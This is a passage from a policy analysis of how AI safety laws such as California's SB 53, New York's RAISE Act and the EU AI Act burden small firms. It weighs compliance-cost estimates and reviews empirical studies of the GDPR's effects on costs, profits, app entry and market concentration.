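This weakens the investors' argument against SB 53 but makes thresholds less useful as a defence of regulation. If legislators lower the compute threshold to catch dangerous models again, the law will reach companies with less money, for which fixed costs matter more. Legislators could instead base the threshold on revenue or AI research spending. But a revenue threshold would give lighter duties to a new laboratory that has raised billions and has nothing to sell yet, and a spending threshold would miss a small company that makes something dangerous cheaply.

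### Compliance beside the cost of a model

The second reply is that the firms the rules do cover can easily afford to comply. The usual evidence is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which the non-profit The Future Society published while EU institutions were negotiating the final Act. It estimates what developers of general-purpose models would have paid to comply with Article 28b, the European Parliament's version of the rules and the strictest under discussion.

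The estimate has three parts. Internal evaluations of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations cost €362,500, which pays five extra employees San Francisco salaries for three months. Outside evaluators cost €101,162, which includes a second evaluation in case the model fails the first. Documentation and a quality management system add a flat €360,000, based on the Commission's impact assessment. The Future Society assumes that internal evaluations take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, and that outside evaluations also become more expensive.

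| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society calls these costs negligible and concludes that the EU could safely impose stricter rules from 10²⁴ operations upwards. The table also shows that the burden is strongly regressive. From the top row to the bottom, investment rises about 33-fold and compliance cost 1.7-fold, so the smallest developer's cost as a share of investment is 19 times the largest's. Fitting the cost model to those two rows, with investment in place of revenue, gives a fixed cost of about €805,000 and a variable cost of 0.03%. Both sides could cite this table, because small developers bear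 a larger share, but even the smallest developer's 1.34% would rarely decide whether a company enters the market.

However, the 1.34% figure depends heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society includes the full price of buying chips and other hardware, arguing that cloud providers often lacked large enough clusters for frontier training. It also assumes that every developer spends €41 million on staff, half of what OpenAI spent in 2022. This €41 million makes up about two thirds of the total investment at 10²⁴.

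A startup might rent its computing and employ far fewer people. At O'Keefe and Frazier's 2023 price, 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1 million. If the startup also spent €5 million on staff, compliance at €824,000 would take about 14% of its budget, which could well affect whether it enters the market. It could save money by paying European salaries, which The Future Society puts at a half to a third of those in San Francisco. The final Act also reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes only above 10²⁵ operations. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the largest developers can afford such rules, but much weaker evidence about a small company just above a low threshold.

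An estimate by Rinehart, a critic of these laws, helps defenders of the RAISE Act. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked leading language models to read a draft of the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. Rinehart says the first year would effectively require a full-time employee, and takes the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law might be.

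The draft covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. At $148 an hour, the consultant's rate in Rinehart's earlier study, the first year of compliance would cost between $158,000 and $416,000, or 0.16% to 0.42% of the cost of training one such model. The estimate relies on language models' guesses about hours of work, which are weak evidence, and it leaves out auditors' fees. But even ten times the highest figure would be only about 4% of the training cost. The draft's penalties could be much larger, at 5% of compute costs for a first violation and up to 15% for later ones.

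### Moving the cost to model developers

Not all small companies want lighter rules for general-purpose models. During the negotiations over the AI Act in 2023, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argued that regulating the dominant models would help SMEs innovate. Most SMEs build on models they didn't train and can't inspect. If the developer doesn't have to test and document a model, each company that uses it may have to do that work, or sell a product whose risks it can't assess.

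One developer can do this work once for all its customers. If a model has 1,000 business customers, The Future Society's €824,000 comes to €824 each. The developer may well pass that cost on, but if it charges by usage, startups pay a small variable cost instead of a fixed one, and small customers pay less than large ones. This is a good argument for putting duties on the developer, at least where they concern the model itself. A startup that builds a high-risk product must still assess and document its own system. Engine's objection to SB 1047 also applies, since developers who face heavier liability may release fewer models for startups to use.

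Costs can also shift to small firms. A bank or hospital that buys software from an exempt startup may have duties of its own, and can demand documents, tests and audit rights as a condition of the contract. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their component suppliers, setting out the information and technical access the providers need. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

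Each large customer then counts like another legal regime in the formula for overlapping rules. A startup with twelve such customers does most of the work once if they all accept the same documents, but bears much of the cost again for each customer that sends its own questionnaire. Exempting suppliers from the law doesn't solve this, but standard documents that every customer accepts would help.

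### Letting AI do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, propose reducing the fixed cost itself. They expect AI agents to do much of the compliance work, including testing models, monitoring for incidents, following changes in the law and filing reports. A legislature could therefore pass a rule now with what they call an "automatability trigger", which delays the rule's effect until AI can do most of this work cheaply.

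Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Testing for this ability currently takes human experts, whom a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and that every covered firm could use it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model. The exact numbers are placeholders.

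A compute or revenue threshold exempts small firms from the cost of compliance without reducing it for the rest, while a trigger limits the cost for everyone. In the earlier example of the smallest viable firm, cutting the fixed cost from €300,000 to €10,000 would lower the revenue a firm needs from about €1.6 million to €53,000. The burden would still be regressive, but it would keep very few companies out of the market.

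The law professor Paul Ohm expects automation to bring most compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of these costs to remain, because some tests need human participants and some rules impose waiting periods. If a law made developers hold back a model for six months, no AI system could shorten the delay. Small firms would also save less if only a few vendors sold approved tools and could charge high prices for them.

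The greatest risk of a trigger is its timing. An AI system that can help someone make a pathogen may arrive before a reliable automated test for that ability, so the law would not be in force when people first needed it. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this and say whether to use a trigger depends on whether lawmakers worry more about regulating too early or too late. A trigger therefore suits rules about paperwork better than rules against catastrophic harm, where even a short delay could lead to losses far greater than the cost of compliance.

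## What studies of compliance costs and firm size show

Critics and supporters of AI regulation both rely mainly on forecasts of its cost. For older rules, economists can measure what firms spent, how their profits changed and how many new products appeared. The closest comparison is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Several studies of older rules suggest that small firms fared worse than large ones, but fixed compliance costs are only one possible reason.

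### Compliance work as a share of wages

The broadest measurement covers all the rules American businesses face. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work. They judged how closely each of 19,636 work tasks relates to regulation, then combined those judgments with a survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average share is 1.34% on their strictest definition and 3.33% on a broader one that includes tax.

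The share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. At its peak it is about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest, according to the version that Trebbi and Zhang published in the Review of Financial Studies. In the cost model, the burden can only fall as a firm grows, because the fixed cost F stays the same. This fits the American figures above about 500 employees, but below that the share rises with size instead of falling.

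The most likely reason is that F rises as a firm grows. Many American rules exempt small firms, so a growing firm keeps taking on new duties. Trebbi and colleagues tested this against the possibility that inspectors leave small firms alone. They looked at how spending on each task changed when federal agencies changed their requirements and when the agencies hired more enforcement staff. Work that responds to requirements accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. Work that responds to enforcement took about the same share of wages in firms of every size.

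This makes lighter enforcement an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out non-compliance. A small firm that has never heard of a rule spends nothing on complying with it, however many inspectors there are, so in these figures it would look much like an exempt firm.

Above 500 employees, the evidence fits the fixed-cost argument better. Specialists do almost three times as large a share of the compliance work in firms with 5,000 employees as in firms with 50. Firms that operate in several states also spend a larger share of wages on compliance than single-state firms of the same size, which supports the complaint about differing state laws.

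These results compare large firms under the full rules with small firms under a lighter set, a problem Bradford warned about in earlier studies. They therefore don't show that a rule without exemptions would be easy on small firms. Trebbi and colleagues cite Hopkins (1995), who found that paperwork and tax compliance cost the smallest firms about twice as much, relative to turnover, as the largest. A startup below SB 53's thresholds is like an exempt American firm, while one with a high-risk product in the EU, where most of the duties apply at every size, is closer to the firms Hopkins studied.

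The peak at 500 employees should also worry startups that expect to grow, since it is twice the EU's size limit for SMEs. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) argues that exemptions for SMEs don't help these startups, which must plan for compliance from the beginning or redo the work later.

Trebbi and colleagues' measure leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants. In industry surveys, these make up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a startup with no compliance staff may buy most of its compliance from outsiders. The measure also leaves out founders' unpaid time, doesn't separate out the cost of setting up a compliance system, and covers only existing firms. These omissions probably understate the burden on the smallest firms, and they matter most for the claim about entry.

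### What the GDPR did to costs and profits

Much of the work the GDPR requires is similar to what the AI Act requires. Under the GDPR, firms must document how they use personal data, assess risks and, in many cases, appoint a data protection officer. They must also let people see, correct and delete their data.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), a working paper revised in February 2026, used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar firms in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and did 15% less computing. Demirer and colleagues inferred from these choices that the law had raised the cost of data by 22% on average, with smaller increases for larger firms.

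The effect on total costs was much smaller. Data makes up only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing together, and most firms spend far more on other things, such as labour. Demirer and colleagues estimate that variable production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing.

The 0.62% is an increase in variable costs (v in the cost model) and doesn't measure fixed costs (F), so supporters of regulation can't use it to show that the GDPR was cheap for startups. A one-off payment to a lawyer doesn't change the cost of storing another gigabyte, so it wouldn't appear in these estimates. The study does show that v can be regressive too.

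A small rise in v can still matter to a firm with thin margins. Under the invented rule from earlier, F is €300,000. If all of a software firm's other costs rise by 0.62%, its smallest viable revenue rises from €1.58 million to €1.62 million at a 20% margin, and from €7.5 million to €8.8 million at a 5% margin.

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) is more useful on fixed costs. Frey and Presidente compared companies outside the EU in industries that sell more or less to EU consumers. Among technology companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the EU was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits after the GDPR took effect. Sales didn't change, and one-off expenses rose while ordinary operating expenses did not. The fall in profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019, although the data for that year cover only about half as many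 companies.

A large set-up cost would produce roughly this pattern. If customers had left or advertising had stopped working, sales should have fallen as well. But wage bills also rose, which suggests that some of the cost was ongoing. Frey and Presidente don't insist that the GDPR caused the changes.

Frey and Presidente's evidence on firm size is weaker than the claim in their abstract that smaller companies bore the main burden. When they measured size by employees, the fall in profits was about two percentage points larger at small firms. When they used total assets, only small firms had a significant fall, and when they used sales, there was no difference. "Small" here means below the national average in a database of mostly large, established companies, so few of these firms would resemble a startup.

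An earlier draft, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, reported much larger effects and is still online.

| | 2022 draft | 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the data | 698,124 in 61 countries | 276,638 in 31 countries |
| Companies based in the EU | Included | Left out of the main estimates |
| Profits, all industries | −8% | No significant change |
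| Sales, all industries | −2% | No significant change |
| Profits, technology companies | Small ones fell by almost twice the average; large ones had no significant change | −2.1% |

EU companies sell mostly to other EU countries, so in the draft any shock to the European economy after 2018 could have looked like an effect of the GDPR. To address this, the published article drops EU companies and adjusts for economic conditions in the EU. These changes altered the result, so the draft's 8% figure is out of date.

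### Apps that never appeared

The most striking evidence on entry comes from mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47% in the following quarters. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

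Janßen and colleagues don't attribute all of this to compliance costs. In their model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the one-off cost of developing it. The GDPR raises that cost, but it also lowers revenue, because developers need users' consent before using their data for targeted advertising. Raising the cost by €1,000 deters the same apps as lowering expected revenue by €1,000, so counting new apps can't separate the two effects. The finding that apps launched after the GDPR had more users on average can't separate them either, since an app needs more users whether it costs more to build or earns less per user.

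A survey of 650 German app developers suggests that the GDPR raised costs and reduced revenue for some of them. When asked about the challenges of the GDPR, 85% mentioned administrative burdens and 48% mentioned additional costs. Of those who relied on advertising, 38% said their revenue had fallen. One developer in seven had withdrawn an app, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

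The distinction matters for AI policy because simpler paperwork would reduce only the compliance cost. Advertising brought in more than two thirds of all app revenue in these years, so a law restricting the use of personal data was bound to reduce that revenue. An AI company that charges businesses a subscription has less to lose from such a restriction, so the 47% is a poor guide to how the AI Act would affect it.

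The estimate also has no good comparison group. The GDPR applies to any app that processes the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had few unaffected apps to compare. They also count apps rather than firms, and a company that withdrew three of its ten apps may have stayed in business.

### Why large vendors gained

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, give two reasons why a privacy law might favour large companies. Large companies have more resources for compliance, and their business customers may prefer them because their products are better. Only the first reason concerns fixed compliance costs.

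*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) covers the vendors that supply more than 27,000 of the most popular websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, these websites cut their use of such vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the leading vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%. In a 2022 working paper, Johnson and colleagues report that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, which regulators had examined most closely.

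Websites removed small vendors within a week, so the change probably came from customers' decisions rather than from vendors going bankrupt. A website that shares its visitors' data takes on some legal risk with each vendor, and it can reduce that risk by keeping only the vendors it values or trusts most. Fixed costs may still have contributed, if small vendors couldn't afford to prove quickly that they complied. But a small vendor with no compliance costs could also have lost customers. Exempting it from the law would not have helped, and might have made it look riskier. AI startups that sell to banks and hospitals could have the same problem.

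The GDPR does not seem to have harmed every part of the internet. Demirer and colleagues cite Zhuo and colleagues (2021), who compared countries inside and outside the law's reach and found no short-term effect on the agreements through which internet networks connect to each other. This is weak evidence about fixed costs at startups, though, because carrying traffic between networks depends much less on personal data than advertising does.

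Studies of venture capital are also hard to interpret. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that American investors' deals in EU ventures fell from around 80 a month in 2014 to 50 after the GDPR took effect, while their deals in American ventures rose from 200 to about 350. That fits the claim that the law made European startups less attractive. But European investors made fewer deals in both the EU and the US, which compliance costs at European startups can't easily explain.

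Johnson (2022) reviews the GDPR studies in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* and concludes that most found harm to firms and that smaller firms suffered more. Johnson also warns that compliance and enforcement varied with firm size. By September 2022 regulators had published 1,279 fines. Most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google or its parent company. If many small firms did less than the law required, these studies understate what full compliance would have cost them.

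### Studies of AI rules

There is much less research on AI rules themselves. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so economists can only study how companies have reacted in anticipation.

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, found no sustained, statistically significant change in EU approvals or new patents for medical devices that use AI after the Act was announced. The only exception was in OECD data, where averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. This is mildly reassuring, but medical devices are an easy case because their makers already follow strict rules and usually have the quality management system that a startup in a less regulated field would lack.

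Comparing the number of AI startups in the EU and the United States before and after the Act would not isolate the law's effect, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the Act's proposal and its adoption. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found that as generative AI spread, industries more exposed to it had 20% more startup formation than less exposed ones. If American industries were more exposed, or adopted the technology sooner, the number of startups would have grown faster in the United States than in the EU even without a European law.

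Investment totals are also a poor measure of how many new firms enter the market. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. A few such deals can raise the total even in a year when fewer small companies find funding.

### What surveys of small firms measure

With so little data on entry, much of the debate relies on surveys. A 2022 survey covered 113 AI startups in the EU, along with venture capital investors. According to KI Bundesverband, the German AI Association, 73% of the investors expected the AI Act to make European startups less competitive, and between 33% and 50% of the startups' AI systems would count as high-risk, several times the 10% that Renda and colleagues had assumed. But the startups were judging their products against a draft, and the investors' expectations aren't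 evidence of what startups will pay.

ACT | The App Association, a trade association for small technology companies, commissioned newer surveys on the actual experience of more than 1,000 such firms in the EU, the UK and the United States. In the EU and UK, 58% of developers said regulation had delayed their launches, compared with 44% in the United States, which has no comparable law. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that a third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60% had not.

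ACT's estimate that delays cost European firms $109,000 to $375,000 a year on average is much less reliable. Most of it is savings that firms would have made if AI models had reached them sooner. ACT calculates these savings by multiplying a firm's operating expenses, $1.75 million, by the length of the delay and by four fractions, such as the 85% of firms that save money with AI. But it leaves out how much they save. The median saving in the survey is 8.9% of costs, and including it lowers the estimate considerably.

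| Average yearly loss per firm | ACT's estimate | With the 8.9% included |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $31,000–62,000 | $31,000–62,000 |
| Lost savings | $78,000–313,000 | $7,000–28,000 |
| Total | $109,000–375,000 | $38,000–90,000 |

Even the lower total depends on ACT's assumption that firms which lost clients lost 5% to 10% of their revenue.

The survey also provides little evidence about fixed compliance costs. Six in ten of the European firms reported late access to the newest AI models, which happens when a large developer holds a product back. This is closer to Engine's argument that startups suffer when rules discourage their suppliers. ACT blames several laws, including the GDPR and the EU's Digital Markets Act, and groups EU firms with British ones, which the AI Act covers only if they do business in the EU. All the respondents were small, so the survey can't show whether large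 companies had an easier time.

Uncertainty about the rules may do more damage than the cost of following them. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* argues that there is stronger evidence of harm from uncertainty than from regulation itself. PerceptIn's experience is consistent with this, as are the interviews with German companies that had to guess what unfinished technical standards would require. If Brookings is right, clear standards would help startups more than an exemption with unclear limits, and postponing the EU's duties will help only if the standards are ready when the duties take effect.

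Nobody can yet measure what a small company pays to make a high-risk AI system comply with the EU's AI Act, or how many founders decide against building one. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but it covers too few developers to show how costs vary with firm size. A better test will be possible in the EU from December 2027. Researchers could compare European startups that make high-risk products, such as recruitment software, with those whose AI products fall outside the high-risk categories. Both groups would operate in the same economy and have the same access to new models. The comparison would have to begin well before 2027, though, because some founders may already be avoiding high-risk products.
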